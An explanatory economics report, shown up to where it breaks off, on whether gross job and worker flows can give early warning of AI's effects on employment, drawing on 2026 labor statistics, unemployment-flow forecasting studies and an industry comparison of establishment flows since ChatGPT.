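# Gross job and worker flows as early indicators of transformative AI

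## Net change and gross flows

Gross job flows are the jobs that employers add and cut, and gross worker flows are the people who start and leave jobs. The net change in employment, the figure in the headlines, is the difference between such flows. In October 2026, employers in the United States hired about 5.4 million people, while about 5.2 million quit, lost their jobs or left for other reasons, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). The Bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026), which draws on a separate payroll survey, put that month's employment gain at 165,000. A month later the Bureau revised the gain to 144,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). The roughly 10.6 million hires and separations in October were more than seventy times that net gain.

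Net change is employment at the end of a period minus employment at the start. Gross flows are all the gains and all the losses, counted separately. Large gains can cancel large losses, so a small net change is compatible with almost any amount of movement. This is why people who want early warning of an economic transformation by artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in gross flows. If AI removed a few hundred thousand jobs a month in some lines of work while employers added about as many in others, payroll employment would barely change, and the disruption would show up only in the flows.

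Small revisions to hires or separations can also change the net figure a lot, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. After receiving more reports from employers, the Bureau raised its estimates of September 2026 hires by 67,000 and separations by 81,000. Each revision was less than 2 percent of the flow but larger than that month's entire payroll gain, which the Bureau estimated at 60,000 in early November and revised to 3,000 in December.

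### Job creation and job destruction

The Bureau measures job flows at establishments, such as shops, warehouses and dental practices. It defines an establishment as an economic unit that usually occupies one physical location and has one main activity. For each private establishment, the Bureau compares employment in the last month of one quarter with employment in the last month of the next. Job creation is the sum of all increases at establishments that opened or expanded, and job destruction is the sum of all decreases at establishments that contracted or closed. An establishment with the same headcount on both dates adds nothing to either sum, even if workers joined or left in between.

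The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) reports job creation of 7,381,000 and job destruction of 7,293,000 from December 2025 to March 2026, a net gain of 88,000. If both flows had been 700,000 larger, the net gain would still have been 88,000.

The split also helps to explain why net growth fell by 521,000, from 609,000 in the previous quarter. Job creation dropped by 478,000 while job destruction rose by only 43,000, so lower creation accounted for more than nine tenths of the slowdown. A wave of closures could have produced the same net figure for a different reason.

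To compare periods or industries of different sizes, one needs rates, and the choice of denominator matters. Employment at the start is the obvious candidate, but it fails for a new establishment, which starts from zero. The economists Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and Scott Schuh, whose work on American factories set the standard for the field, divide instead by the average of employment at the start and at the end:

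g = (E₁ − E₀) ÷ ½(E₀ + E₁)

Here g is the establishment's growth rate, E₀ its employment at the start and E₁ its employment at the end. The rate ranges from −200 percent for an establishment that closes to +200 percent for one that opens. It is symmetric for growth and decline, so an establishment that goes from 100 jobs to 130 and back has growth rates of +26 and −26 percent, where ordinary percentages would give +30 and −23. The Bureau uses the same denominator. The rates also add and subtract as the numbers of jobs do, so the creation rate minus the destruction rate equals the net growth rate.

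The two summary measures below use job creation (C), job destruction (D) and average employment over the period (Z), all summed across establishments.

- Job reallocation rate = (C + D) ÷ Z
- Excess reallocation = C + D − |C − D|, which one can also divide by Z to get a rate

The job reallocation rate measures how much jobs have shifted among establishments, counting both gains and losses. Excess reallocation excludes the part required by the net change, since an economy with a net gain of 1,000 jobs must create at least 1,000.

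| Establishment | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change | Average | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 130 | +30 | 115 | +26% |
| B | 100 | 75 | −25 | 87.5 | −29% |
| C | 0 | 20 | +20 | 10 | +200% |
| D | 25 | 0 | −25 | 12.5 | −200% |
| All four | 225 | 225 | 0 | 225 | 0% |

Job creation is 30 + 20 = 50 and job destruction is 25 + 25 = 50, so the net change is zero and the job reallocation rate is 100 ÷ 225, or 44 percent. All of this reallocation is excess, because a net change of zero requires none. If establishment B had kept its 100 workers, creation would still have been 50, but destruction would have been 25 and total employment would have risen from 225 to 250. Reallocation would then have been 75 jobs, with 25 needed for the net gain and the other 50 excess.

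Measured job creation and destruction depend on the unit counted. If A and B belong to one company, that company grew from 200 jobs to 205, and counting by firm gives creation of 25 and destruction of 25 across the example, half the earlier figures. The Bureau publishes both versions for the whole economy and notes that its firm totals are lower for this reason. The difference matters somewhat for AI, because a company that closes a call center and enlarges an engineering office has changed a good deal about who works for it, and a count by firm can miss that change entirely.

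The length of the period matters too, because some of the jobs that appear in one quarter vanish in the next. In Davis and Haltiwanger's *Gross Job Creation and Destruction* (1990), a study of American manufacturing from 1972 to 1986, 68 percent of newly created jobs still existed a year later and 81 percent of destroyed jobs had not come back. Most of the reallocation was therefore not seasonal, and Davis and Haltiwanger inferred that it must have forced large numbers of workers to move. They also found that new establishments accounted for only 20 percent of annual job creation, and closures for 25 percent of annual job destruction. In the first quarter of 2026, openings similarly accounted for about a fifth of the jobs created and closings for about a fifth of the jobs destroyed, though these figures cover the whole private sector and three months instead of a year. Looking for the effects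 of AI only in business openings and closings would therefore miss most job creation and destruction.

### Hires and separations

Worker flows count people, while job flows count positions. A separation is any exit from an employer's payroll. Separations in October 2026 consisted of 3.3 million quits, 1.6 million layoffs and discharges, and 334,000 other separations, a category that covers retirements, deaths, disability and transfers to another location of the same firm.

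Suppose the receptionist at a clinic with twenty staff quits in January and the clinic hires a successor in February. The clinic has twenty jobs in both December and March, so job creation and job destruction over that period are both zero, while worker flows are one separation and one hire. If the clinic instead installs an automatic booking system and leaves the position empty, job destruction is one, but the separation still counts as a quit. Employers can shrink a great deal in this way without the reduction appearing in layoff data.

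At any establishment, hires minus separations equals the change in the number of jobs, so worker flows are always at least as large as job flows. Establishment B in the table lost 25 jobs. It may have had 25 departures and no hires, or 40 departures and 15 hires. The second case involves 55 worker movements, 30 more than the number of jobs lost. Economists call this surplus churning.

Davis and Haltiwanger trace worker flows and job flows to different causes in *Measuring Gross Worker and Job Flows*. People enter and leave work because of health, schooling, child rearing, family moves and retirement, which produces worker flows without changing the number of jobs an employer offers. Shifts in markets, competition, costs and the structure of firms change where employers want labor, which creates and destroys jobs at particular establishments and pushes workers between employers or in and out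 of work. AI fits most naturally in the second group, but it can also move workers without changing the number of jobs. An office that replaces ten clerks with ten software specialists has destroyed no jobs by the Bureau's definition, because its headcount is the same. The change appears in worker flows and in the workers' occupations, but not in job creation or job destruction.

Statisticians can also follow people instead of employers. The job-finding rate is the share of unemployed people who get work in a month, and the separation rate is the share of employed people who lose or leave work in a month. This separation rate is lower than the 3.3 percent that the Bureau reported for October from its survey of employers, because that figure also counts people who move directly from one employer to another. The occupational mix, meaning the share of all workers in each occupation, can also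 stay the same while many individuals switch occupations in offsetting directions.

### Exposure, adoption and transformation

These measures contain no information about AI, so researchers link them to it by comparing flows across occupations, industries or firms that differ in AI exposure or AI adoption. AI exposure is the share of an occupation's or industry's tasks that AI could do, or that people are observed using it for. AI adoption is actual use by a particular firm or worker. If AI could do twelve of a bookkeeper's twenty tasks, the occupation's exposure is 60 percent, even in a town where no accounting firm has bought AI software.

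When a firm that uses AI cuts its hiring, the technology may be the cause. When hiring falls in an occupation highly exposed to AI, the cause may be AI, but it may equally be interest rates or a glut of earlier hiring in the same industries. Exposure also need not reduce demand. In October 2026, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) lists both among the professions that seem most vulnerable to displacement by AI. In the same month, layoffs and discharges rose by 25,000 in the information industry, which includes software publishing and telecommunications. These one-month changes point in opposite directions, and neither shows which employers use AI.

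Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. The term describes effects, so a very capable system may not yet be transformative. Over several generations, industrialization moved most workers out of farming and turned nearly stagnant output per person into steady growth. A change of that size would eventually be clear in economy-wide totals, but those for late 2026 do not show one.

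Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports that output per hour worked in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is close to the average pace since the late 1940s. Growth in the quarter itself was at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but single quarters swing widely. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September, a fast pace that the United States has reached in many earlier quarters. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) attributes part of the growth to a boom in AI investment. This is weak evidence of transformation, because company spending on data centers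 and chips raises GDP whether or not other firms have yet changed how they work.

The unemployment rate deserves particular caution. It is the share of the labor force, meaning everyone who works or is looking for work, that is without a job. In November the rate fell by a tenth of a point even though payrolls shrank by 6,000, because people had left the labor force. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, puts the decline in the labor force at about 178,000 in the month and 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at High Frequency Economics, reads the report as a sign of strength, because employers cannot add many jobs when most people who want one already have one. But the rate would also fall if workers who had lost their jobs to AI stopped looking for new ones. Data on who left which job, and whether they found another, could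 at least begin to separate the two cases, which the rate alone cannot do.

Stable employment totals would be consistent with AI having had little effect on the labor market so far, but also with AI having caused large flows that cancel out or are too recent to have accumulated. Gross flows can help distinguish these possibilities if they change before the totals do and if the data are available in time. Whether flows change first depends partly on arithmetic and partly on whether employers begin by cutting posts, leaving vacancies empty or changing whom they hire, and on how long these changes take to affect the totals. The Bureau published its October count of hires and separations on December 1. It published job creation and destruction for the quarter ending in March on October 28, almost seven months after the quarter ended. By then it had already released payroll totals for every month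 through September.

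## How far ahead of the totals flows can run

Flows can change before the totals for two reasons. One is cancellation. When job creation and job destruction rise by the same amount, both flows jump at once, but the net change stays the same for as long as the two increases match, which could be a year or a decade. The totals move only when the increases stop matching, for instance because the growing industries have all the staff they want, and we can't tell from the arithmetic when that will happen.

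The other reason is that a total takes time to catch up when the flows that feed it change. The number of unemployed people is a stock, like the water in a bathtub. If the tap opens wider while the drain stays the same, the level starts to rise but takes a while to reach its new height. One can calculate how long this lead lasts.

### How quickly unemployment catches up

Let u be the unemployment rate, s the monthly separation rate and f the monthly job-finding rate, and assume for now that nobody enters or leaves the labor force. Employed people make up 1 − u of the labor force, so:

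change in u per month = s(1 − u) − fu

Unemployment stops changing when the inflow, s(1 − u), equals the outflow, fu. Solving for u gives the steady-state rate, which economists write as u*:

u* = s ÷ (s + f)

This is the rate that unemployment would eventually reach if both flows stayed as they are. Putting u* back into the first equation gives a simpler version of it:

change in u per month = (s + f)(u* − u)

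Unemployment moves toward u* at a rate of s + f times the remaining gap, so half of any gap closes in about 0.69 ÷ (s + f) months.

If a market with high, American-style turnover has a monthly separation rate s of 1.3 percent, and its monthly job-finding rate f falls from 28 to 22 percent, the steady-state unemployment rate rises from 1.3 ÷ 29.3, or 4.4 percent, to 1.3 ÷ 23.3, or 5.6 percent. The gap between actual and steady-state unemployment closes at a rate of 0.233 a month, so half of it closes in about three months. Unemployment rises because unemployed people take longer to find work, although layoffs have not increased.

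In a sluggish market, the monthly separation rate s might be 0.6 percent and the monthly job-finding rate f might fall from 9 to 7 percent, nearly the same proportional drop. The steady-state unemployment rate rises from 6.3 to 7.9 percent, but the gap between actual and steady-state unemployment closes by only about 7.6 percent a month, so it takes about nine months to halve.

| Months after job finding falls | Unemployment, brisk market | Unemployment, sluggish market |
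|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| 12 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| 24 | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Eventually | 5.6% | 7.9% |

After one month, unemployment in the brisk market is up by about 0.2 points, a rise few people would remark on. Anyone who knew both flow rates could already calculate that it was heading for 5.6 percent. Knowing the flow rates is more useful in the sluggish market, where unemployment has moved only 60 percent of the way to its new level after a full year.

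The calculation is valid only if the flow rates stay constant. If job finding in the brisk market returned to 28 percent after two months, unemployment would peak at about 4.9 percent, well below 5.6 percent.

### The forecasting record

Barnichon and Nekarda (2012), in *The Ins and Outs of Forecasting Unemployment*, tested whether this arithmetic helps real forecasters. They found that in the United States the two rates summed to 0.62 a month on average between 1951 and 2011, enough to close 90 percent of a gap in about four months, compared with about ten in the brisk market above. Part of the difference is that their outflow rate counts everyone who leaves unemployment, including people who give up looking for work, whereas f above counts only those who find it. Closing 90 percent of the gap took about three months in tight labor markets, five in slack ones and an unprecedented nine in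 the recession of 2008–09, when far fewer people than usual were leaving unemployment.

For the test, they estimated the two flow rates each month from the number of unemployed people and the number who had been unemployed for less than five weeks. They forecast the rates with a statistical model fitted to the previous fifteen years of data, which also included new claims for unemployment insurance and an index of job advertising. Then they converted the predicted flows into a predicted unemployment rate with a version of the equation above. They used the labor force figures as the Bureau had published them at the time, so that the model would not benefit from later revisions. For insurance claims and job advertising they had only the revised figures, which may have given the model a slight advantage. They compared its forecasts with those of the Federal Reserve's staff and the Survey of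 Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of economists.

The table gives the root-mean-squared error, in percentage points of unemployment, of 89 forecasts made between 1976 and 2006. This measures the typical size of a miss, giving extra weight to large ones.

| Quarter being forecast | Flow model | Federal Reserve staff | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
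| Next quarter | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Three quarters ahead | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Four quarters ahead | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Barnichon and Nekarda put the near-term gain at about 30 percent over the next-best forecast, although the rounded errors for the current quarter give a figure closer to 25 percent. Only the current-quarter advantage is statistically significant. The advantage is small one quarter ahead and gone at two quarters, and beyond that the flow model does slightly worse than the professional forecasters. Still, the flows contained information that the professionals were not using. A weighted average of the flow model, the professional survey and a simple statistical model had an error about 35 percent smaller than the survey alone for the current quarter, and 15 percent smaller for the next.

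The model's largest gains over a simple extrapolation of past unemployment came at turning points, around the deep recessions of 1973–75, the early 1980s and 2008–09. At the start of a recession, the inflow into unemployment jumps and soon subsides, while the outflow falls later and recovers slowly. Unemployment therefore rises quickly and falls slowly, which is hard to predict from the rate alone.

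Earlier warnings can bring more false alarms, though. In a comment published with the article, Jan Hatzius and Sven Jari Stehn of Goldman Sachs applied a simple recession rule to the steady-state rate. The rule gives a signal when the three-month average of unemployment rises more than 0.35 points. With actual unemployment, the signal came on average in the month the recession began. With unemployment predicted six months ahead from the flows, it came four months earlier, but there were 23 signals for 11 recessions. Raising the threshold removed false alarms but also nearly all of the lead.

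Later tests have been less favorable. Meyer and Tasci (2015), in *Lessons for Forecasting Unemployment in the United States*, confirmed that flows improve forecasts of the current quarter, but found that beyond one quarter ahead the forecasts were no better than those of professionals, and usually worse. Much of the near-term gain came from the insurance claims and job advertising. Brave, Henken and colleagues (2026), in *The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators*, combined estimated flows with thirteen faster series, such as online job postings and internet searches, and tested their method on data from 2018 to early 2026. Their forecasts missed by an average of 0.14 points, against 0.23 for the consensus of forecasters. The improvement came during the pandemic, when unemployment changed sharply, and in ordinary times their forecasts were statistically no better than the consensus.

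The lead is longer in Europe, as the sluggish market in the example would suggest. Barnichon and Garda (2016), in *Forecasting unemployment across countries*, applied the method to France, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States. By their measure, about 44 percent of unemployed Americans left unemployment within a month (a monthly rate of 0.58), compared with about 6 percent of unemployed Germans (a rate of 0.06). Unemployment closes 90 percent of the gap in about four months in the United States and in almost three years in Germany. One year ahead, the professionals' error was 79 percent larger than the flow model's in Spain and 49 percent larger in Germany, but the professionals were more accurate in the United States.

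Slow flows give a longer warning only if changes in them persist. Barnichon and Garda calculated when a one-time jump in separations would have its largest effect on unemployment. If 85 percent of the jump carried over from each quarter to the next, the effect would peak after about two quarters in the United States and four in Germany. If only 60 percent carried over, the German peak would come in less than two quarters, and most of the extra warning would be gone.

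### Why recessions are an imperfect rehearsal

Everything in this record concerns the business cycle, and it transfers only partly to a technological shift.

The forecasting models are fitted to past years, in which a disturbed flow tended to return to its average, but a flow disturbed by a lasting change in technology might never do so. Barnichon and Garda found a hint of this problem in Spain, Japan and the United States, where separations had strong long-run trends. In those countries, holding the flows at their latest values sometimes beat the full model at long horizons, because the full model kept forecasting a return to average.

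The size of the gap between the steady-state rate and actual unemployment also depends on how fast the steady-state rate moves. A recession moves it a long way within months, which opens a visible gap. If AI instead raised it by one point, evenly over three years, unemployment in the brisk market would trail it by 1 ÷ 0.233 months, or about four, and the gap would settle at roughly 0.12 points. According to Brave and colleagues, the Bureau's margin of error for a one-month change in unemployment is about 0.22 points at 90 percent confidence. A gap of 0.12 points would therefore be very hard to see, and the months of lead would be of little use.

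The tests also evaluated forecasts of total unemployment, which might not change if shifts between occupations offset each other. Recessions usually push most industries in the same direction, so the historical record provides little evidence on whether flows can detect offsetting shifts.

Technological change may not arrive separately from the business cycle. Caballero and Hammour, in *On the Timing and Efficiency of Creative Destruction*, argue that an efficient economy would concentrate job creation and job destruction in recessions, when the production lost to reorganization is worth least. If employers put off reorganizing around AI until the next downturn, the resulting flows would look like those of a recession, at least at first. Caballero and Hammour add that contracting problems between workers and owners of capital can disrupt this pattern and make renovation too slow, a condition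 they call sclerosis. In that case, flows could stay low long after the technology was ready.

The two equations also assume that people stay in the labor force, which is not always true. When participation fell by 2.5 percentage points during the 2008–09 recession and the recovery, the simple flow model barely beat professional forecasters for the current quarter and did worse than them one quarter ahead. Barnichon and Nekarda got better results for those years with a version that also tracks people moving into and out of the labor force. That version would be the better choice for November 2026, when unemployment fell because people had left the labor force.

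### Surge, freeze or no movement

Timing is only part of the difficulty, because theory does not settle which way AI should move the flows.

Employers can adopt a technology by replacing existing jobs with new ones or by renovation, which updates the equipment and keeps the job. *Technological Progress, Job Creation and Job Destruction* (Mortensen and Pissarides, 1998) compares the two. Replacement makes job creation, job destruction, hires and layoffs surge together. In the paper's model, faster productivity growth lowers unemployment when renovation is cheap and raises it once the cost of renovation passes a critical level. *Technological progress* (Mortensen and Pissarides, 1995) includes versions of the model in which faster growth increases gross job reallocation with no clear-cut effect on total employment, and gross flows would be most valuable in that situation.

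*Embodied technological progress, heterogeneous multiworker firms, and unemployment* describes two opposing effects that make the totals ambiguous. Rapid progress makes a new job worth more to employers, so they post more vacancies, which pushes unemployment down (the capitalization effect). It also makes existing jobs obsolete sooner, which pushes unemployment up (the creative-destruction effect).

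A freeze is nearly the reverse of a surge. Employers have already paid to recruit and train their current staff, so when they need less labor they may cut hiring first. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) gives this as one possible explanation for its finding that firms adopting GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, initially hired fewer technical workers without displacing those they had. Another is that the assistant makes beginners' skills less valuable. With fewer openings elsewhere, employees have less reason to quit, so firms have fewer departures to replace and hiring falls further. Job creation also falls, while job destruction may rise for a time at firms that do not replace leavers, then subside as fewer people leave.

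A freeze can leave the unemployment rate unchanged, because u* depends only on the ratio of s to f. If job finding in the brisk market fell from 28 to 21.5 percent while separations fell from 1.3 to 1.0 percent, u* would stay at 4.4 percent. People already out of work would still face a much longer search.

Whether employers choose a surge of layoffs or a hiring freeze can depend on the cost of dismissal. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs at 70 percent of the human wage. On average, the arrival of AI raised unemployment by 4.1 points and reduced human employment by 12.2 workers, while firms expanded from 250 positions to 312. Firms dismissed about 22 people per run, and 94 percent of them found work again at some point. When the simulation ruled out dismissals, human employment still fell by 5.0 workers, because AI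 won openings that people would otherwise have filled. The technology and its price were the same in both versions, but the first would have shown up as a burst of layoffs and rehiring and the second only as reduced hiring of people. Such a small artificial market is a poor guide to the size of the effects in a real economy, but the dependence on firing costs is plausible, and those costs differ a good deal among countries.

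In the third case, renovation, neither job flows nor worker flows change. An office that replaces ten clerks with ten software specialists generates ten separations and ten hires. If it instead retrains the clerks to spend their days checking an AI system's output, it generates none. Work could change enormously in this way, so steady flows are weak evidence that it isn't changing.

The cases can also occur together, and then the flows themselves can cancel out. In an economy with 1,000 jobs, for example, employers might normally create 50 and destroy 50 each quarter, a job reallocation rate of 10 percent.

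| Response to AI | Jobs created | Jobs destroyed | Net change | Job reallocation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% |
| Surge | 70 | 70 | 0 | 14% |
| Freeze | 30 | 30 | 0 | 6% |
| Change inside jobs | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% |
| Surge in half the economy, freeze in the other half | 50 | 50 | 0 | 10% |

The net change is zero in all five rows, and three of them also have the same job reallocation rate. Telling those three apart would require looking at industries or occupations separately.

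The evidence is also weaker when an analyst doesn't know in advance whether AI would raise or lower flows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any AI effect an industry's job reallocation rate rises noticeably in 25 years out of 100, falls noticeably in 25 and stays about the same in 50. An analyst who is sure that AI would cause a surge might expect a rise in 75 years out of 100 and no falls if AI is having an effect. A rise is then three times as likely with an AI effect as without one. If she had put the chance of an effect at 20 percent, seeing a rise should move her to 43 percent.

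A colleague who considers surge, freeze and change inside jobs equally likely is in a worse position. Averaged over the three, he expects a rise in only 33 years out of 100. Seeing a rise should move his probability from 20 percent to 25 percent, and so should seeing a fall, because he hasn't committed to any one of the three patterns.

The remedy is to predict, before the data arrive, which way flows will move for a particular group of workers. Where dismissal is expensive and many people quit each year, the natural prediction is that hiring will fall in the occupations most exposed to AI while layoffs stay the same. Where dismissal is cheap and AI costs much less than the people it replaces, layoffs should rise, and a hiring freeze without layoffs would count against the prediction. Even a successful prediction leaves other explanations open. The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire,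 Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) traces almost 80 percent of the rise in steady-state unemployment since early 2023 to lower job finding. That fits a hiring freeze caused by AI, but employers who were merely cautious about demand would have produced the same pattern.

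## Job creation and destruction at establishments

Job counts at individual establishments are more specific than a national job-finding rate because they separate job losses at existing workplaces from a shortfall in job creation at new ones.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics makes these counts from the unemployment insurance returns that nearly all private employers file each quarter. A return gives the number of employees in each month, and the Bureau links each establishment's returns from one quarter to the next. An opening is an establishment that goes from no employees to some, and a closing is one that goes from some to none. Expansions and contractions are establishments that have employees in both quarters but more or fewer in the second.

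Openings include seasonal reopenings and new branches of existing companies as well as new businesses. A ski lodge that has staff in March, none in June and staff again in December is counted as a closing and later as an opening. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore also counts births and deaths, which require about a year without employees. A supermarket chain's new branch also counts as an opening, although the employer is not new. To find jobs at new companies, researchers use the Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics, an annual series that sorts firms by age.

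AI could shrink existing workplaces quickly and add jobs at new ones slowly, because existing employers already have products and customers. If AI can answer half of the customer questions that a software company employs forty people to handle, and answer them well enough, the company may need fewer people within months. A founder who uses AI to write a new program in a week still has to learn whether anyone wants it, make it reliable and find customers before needing employees. Total employment would dip in the meantime, and anyone who watched only the total might mistake the delay for a permanent loss.

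### New and old firms in the computing era

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, looked for this sequence in the years when computers spread through American workplaces. Both work for micro1, which recruits human experts to train AI models. They used Census data for 1982 to 1998 to break down each year's net change in jobs by firm age.

| Firms | Average net change per year | Lowest year | Highest year |
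|---|---|---|---|
| New that year | +2.78 million | +2.27 million (1982) | +3.40 million (1987) |
| One to five years old | −0.44 million | −1.43 million (1991) | +0.20 million (1984) |
| Six years and older | −0.52 million | −3.35 million (1991) | +1.82 million (1984) |
| All firms | +1.80 million | −2.25 million (1991) | +4.80 million (1984) |

The groups add up to slightly more than the total because the Census Bureau publishes the total separately.

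On these figures, new firms supplied all of the net growth while existing firms shrank. Almost any economy where businesses open and close would show this pattern, because a firm in its first year can only add jobs, whereas the figure for older firms is net of contractions and closings. The yearly range is more useful for finding an early signal. New firms added between 2.3 and 3.4 million jobs every year, in both booms and recessions, while the oldest group swung from a loss of 3.3 million to a gain of 1.8 million. Any effect of a new technology on existing firms would have to stand out from those swings to be detected.

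By 1998, firms that had entered in 1978 or later accounted for 45.7 million payroll jobs, or 42 percent of the total in the Census data, while employment at older firms had fallen by 5.7 million. Together, the firms that entered in a given year still had about 80 percent of their initial jobs five years later, even after closures. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that these figures alone do not show an effect of technology.

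To link employment more closely to technology, they scored 84 industries by how well the automation patents of the 1980s matched the work done in each industry's occupations in 1980. They then tested whether employment had changed differently since 1978 in industries with higher scores, counting firms that existed before 1977 separately from later entrants.

The table gives the difference in employment for an industry one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) more exposed than average, as a percentage of the industry's total employment in 1978. The comparison holds initial size and broad sector constant. Standard errors, which measure each estimate's uncertainty, are in parentheses. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

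| Year | Firms from before 1977 | Firms that entered from 1977 | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | −4.95 (1.84) | +0.82 (1.28) | −4.13 (2.13) |
| 1986 | −5.58 (3.12) | +2.80 (2.32) | −2.78 (3.76) |
| 1989 | −5.77 (4.56) | +5.62 (3.45) | −0.15 (5.76) |
| 1998 | −9.39 (6.57) | +5.94 (7.17) | −3.46 (9.77) |

The point estimates follow the predicted order. Old firms in exposed industries had fallen behind by 1982, newer firms there pulled ahead later in the decade, and by 1989 the two differences nearly cancelled out. Esposito and Zhang describe the loss at old firms as precise through the 1980s, but only their yearly estimates for 1982 and 1983 are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The later gain at newer firms is not significant in any year.

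Computers may not have caused the early loss either. The deep recession of 1982 hurt some industries more than others. The patents also date from the same decade as the job losses, so some industries may have attracted automation patents because they were struggling. When Esposito and Zhang added a measure of technologies that assist workers, the 1998 shortfall at old firms shrank from 9.4 points to 0.9. When they replaced patents with a score for how routine an industry's mental work was, the differences were small and imprecise. The computing era is consistent with losses first and gains later, but it is weak evidence for that order.

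### A model of the delay

The model in the same paper shows how the delay could arise. In the model, firms make products by completing many small tasks. A person takes one hour to do a task. An AI system needs an amount of computing power that varies by task, plus twelve minutes of a person's time to review and correct the result. A firm gives a task to AI when the computing and review together cost no more than an hour of the person's labor.

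Founders start projects, which require their own time and some hired help. On average, a project lasts almost five years before it is completed or abandoned. Only a completed project becomes a product that needs regular staff. Esposito and Zhang separate founders' own hours from paid hours because a founder who works alone is not on a payroll.

They then make AI 50 percent more efficient in its use of computing power and cut the basic effort of starting a project by a quarter. The effect on paid hours depends on how fast sales of existing products can grow. If firms could lower their prices and expand at once, paid hours would fall by only 0.07 percent, since the extra sales would need almost as many hours as AI had saved. If expansion takes time, with half of the gap closing in about three and a half years, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent immediately, because automation removes 4.75 percent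 and hiring for new projects adds back only 0.17 percent. Real wages drop by 9 percent, which makes expansion cheaper and speeds the recovery.

A gradual gain causes a much smaller dip. The table shows the same total improvement arriving at different speeds.

| Years for the efficiency gain to spread | Deepest fall in paid hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| None (sudden) | 4.58% | 3.1 |
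| 2 | 1.09% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 0.40% | 6.1 |
| 7 | 0.23% | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.07% | 7.3 |

The logic resembles that of a slowly rising steady-state unemployment rate. The shortfall stays small because existing products expand and new ones arrive while the savings are still coming in. Esposito and Zhang think seven years most closely matches how quickly people and firms have adopted AI so far.

The gross changes in paid hours are larger than the net change. Fifteen years into the seven-year case, products that existed at the start use fewer paid hours than they otherwise would have, by an amount equal to 1.80 percent of all initial paid hours. Newer products and hired development use more, by 2.12 percent of the same total. The net gain is 0.32 percent, about a sixth of either gross change. This is the paper's strongest argument for watching the flows, but these changes take fifteen years to reach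 about 2 percent, whereas American private employers create jobs equal to roughly 5 percent of employment in an ordinary quarter and destroy about as many.

Esposito and Zhang chose many of the model's settings to define a scenario rather than estimating them from data, so the recovery in the model is not a forecast. If people take much more leisure as they grow richer, paid hours are still 0.5 percent below their starting level after fifteen years and do not recover within the 25 years of the simulation. The shock is also modest for a technology that might transform the economy. It is a single 50 percent gain in efficiency, and a person must still spend a fifth of the original time on every task that AI takes over. If AI systems came to need almost no review, new products would have to replace considerably more hours.

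### Establishment flows since late 2022

Esposito and Zhang repeated their industry comparison for 72 industries, using the Bureau's establishment flows from the last quarter of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to the first quarter of 2026. They measured an industry's AI exposure as the share of its tasks that a language model like the one behind ChatGPT, or software built on such a model, could help people do in half the time. Exposure averaged 34 percent across the industries, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points.

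The figures below are cumulative over the whole period and expressed as a percentage of each industry's employment in 2019.

| Jobs gained or lost | Average industry | Difference for one standard deviation more exposure | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At openings | +16.2% | +0.24 | 1.91 |
| At existing establishments, including closings | −13.6% | −1.09 | 1.85 |
| At all establishments | +2.6% | −0.85 | 0.98 |

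All three differences are smaller than their standard errors, so job changes at new or existing establishments did not differ detectably between exposed industries and others. Losses at existing establishments were large, at 13.6 percent of employment, but no faster than between 2019 and 2022, and openings more than replaced them. The differences were also close to zero from the end of 2019 to the end of 2022, so an earlier divergence is not masking a later effect.

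Without controls, industries one standard deviation more exposed had lost 0.57 percent of employment by the end of 2023 (standard error 0.27), which looks like an early signal. The loss was 0.39 percent (standard error 0.42) when they were compared only with industries of similar size in the same sector. The second estimate deserves more weight because the first also includes whatever else happened to software, media and finance in 2023.

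Esposito and Zhang warn that their result is consistent with both a gradual effect of AI on payrolls and no effect at all. In the seven-year version of their model, losses at existing employers build up over about five years and would still have been within the margin of error by early 2026. They expect a real effect to appear inside occupations, and in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs, before it appears in an industry's payroll.

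They are more confident that no sudden gain has occurred, because a 4.6 percent fall in paid hours would have caused a visible break in total payrolls. That conclusion is reasonable for a shock of the size they simulated. But they concede that total payrolls only loosely limit how large any decline could have been, because the same years include the recovery from the pandemic and other shocks.

The parallel with the computing era is also weaker because the data for that era identified new firms, while the establishment flows count a bank's new branch as an opening, just like a startup's first office. A surge of new firms could therefore be offset by a slowdown in branch openings, leaving total openings unchanged.

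### New firms since ChatGPT

Studies that look directly at new firms do find a response to AI. They differ from the industry comparison partly in how they define exposure. Founding a company involves tasks such as testing an idea, building a prototype and finding customers, which differ from the tasks that employees in the same industry perform.

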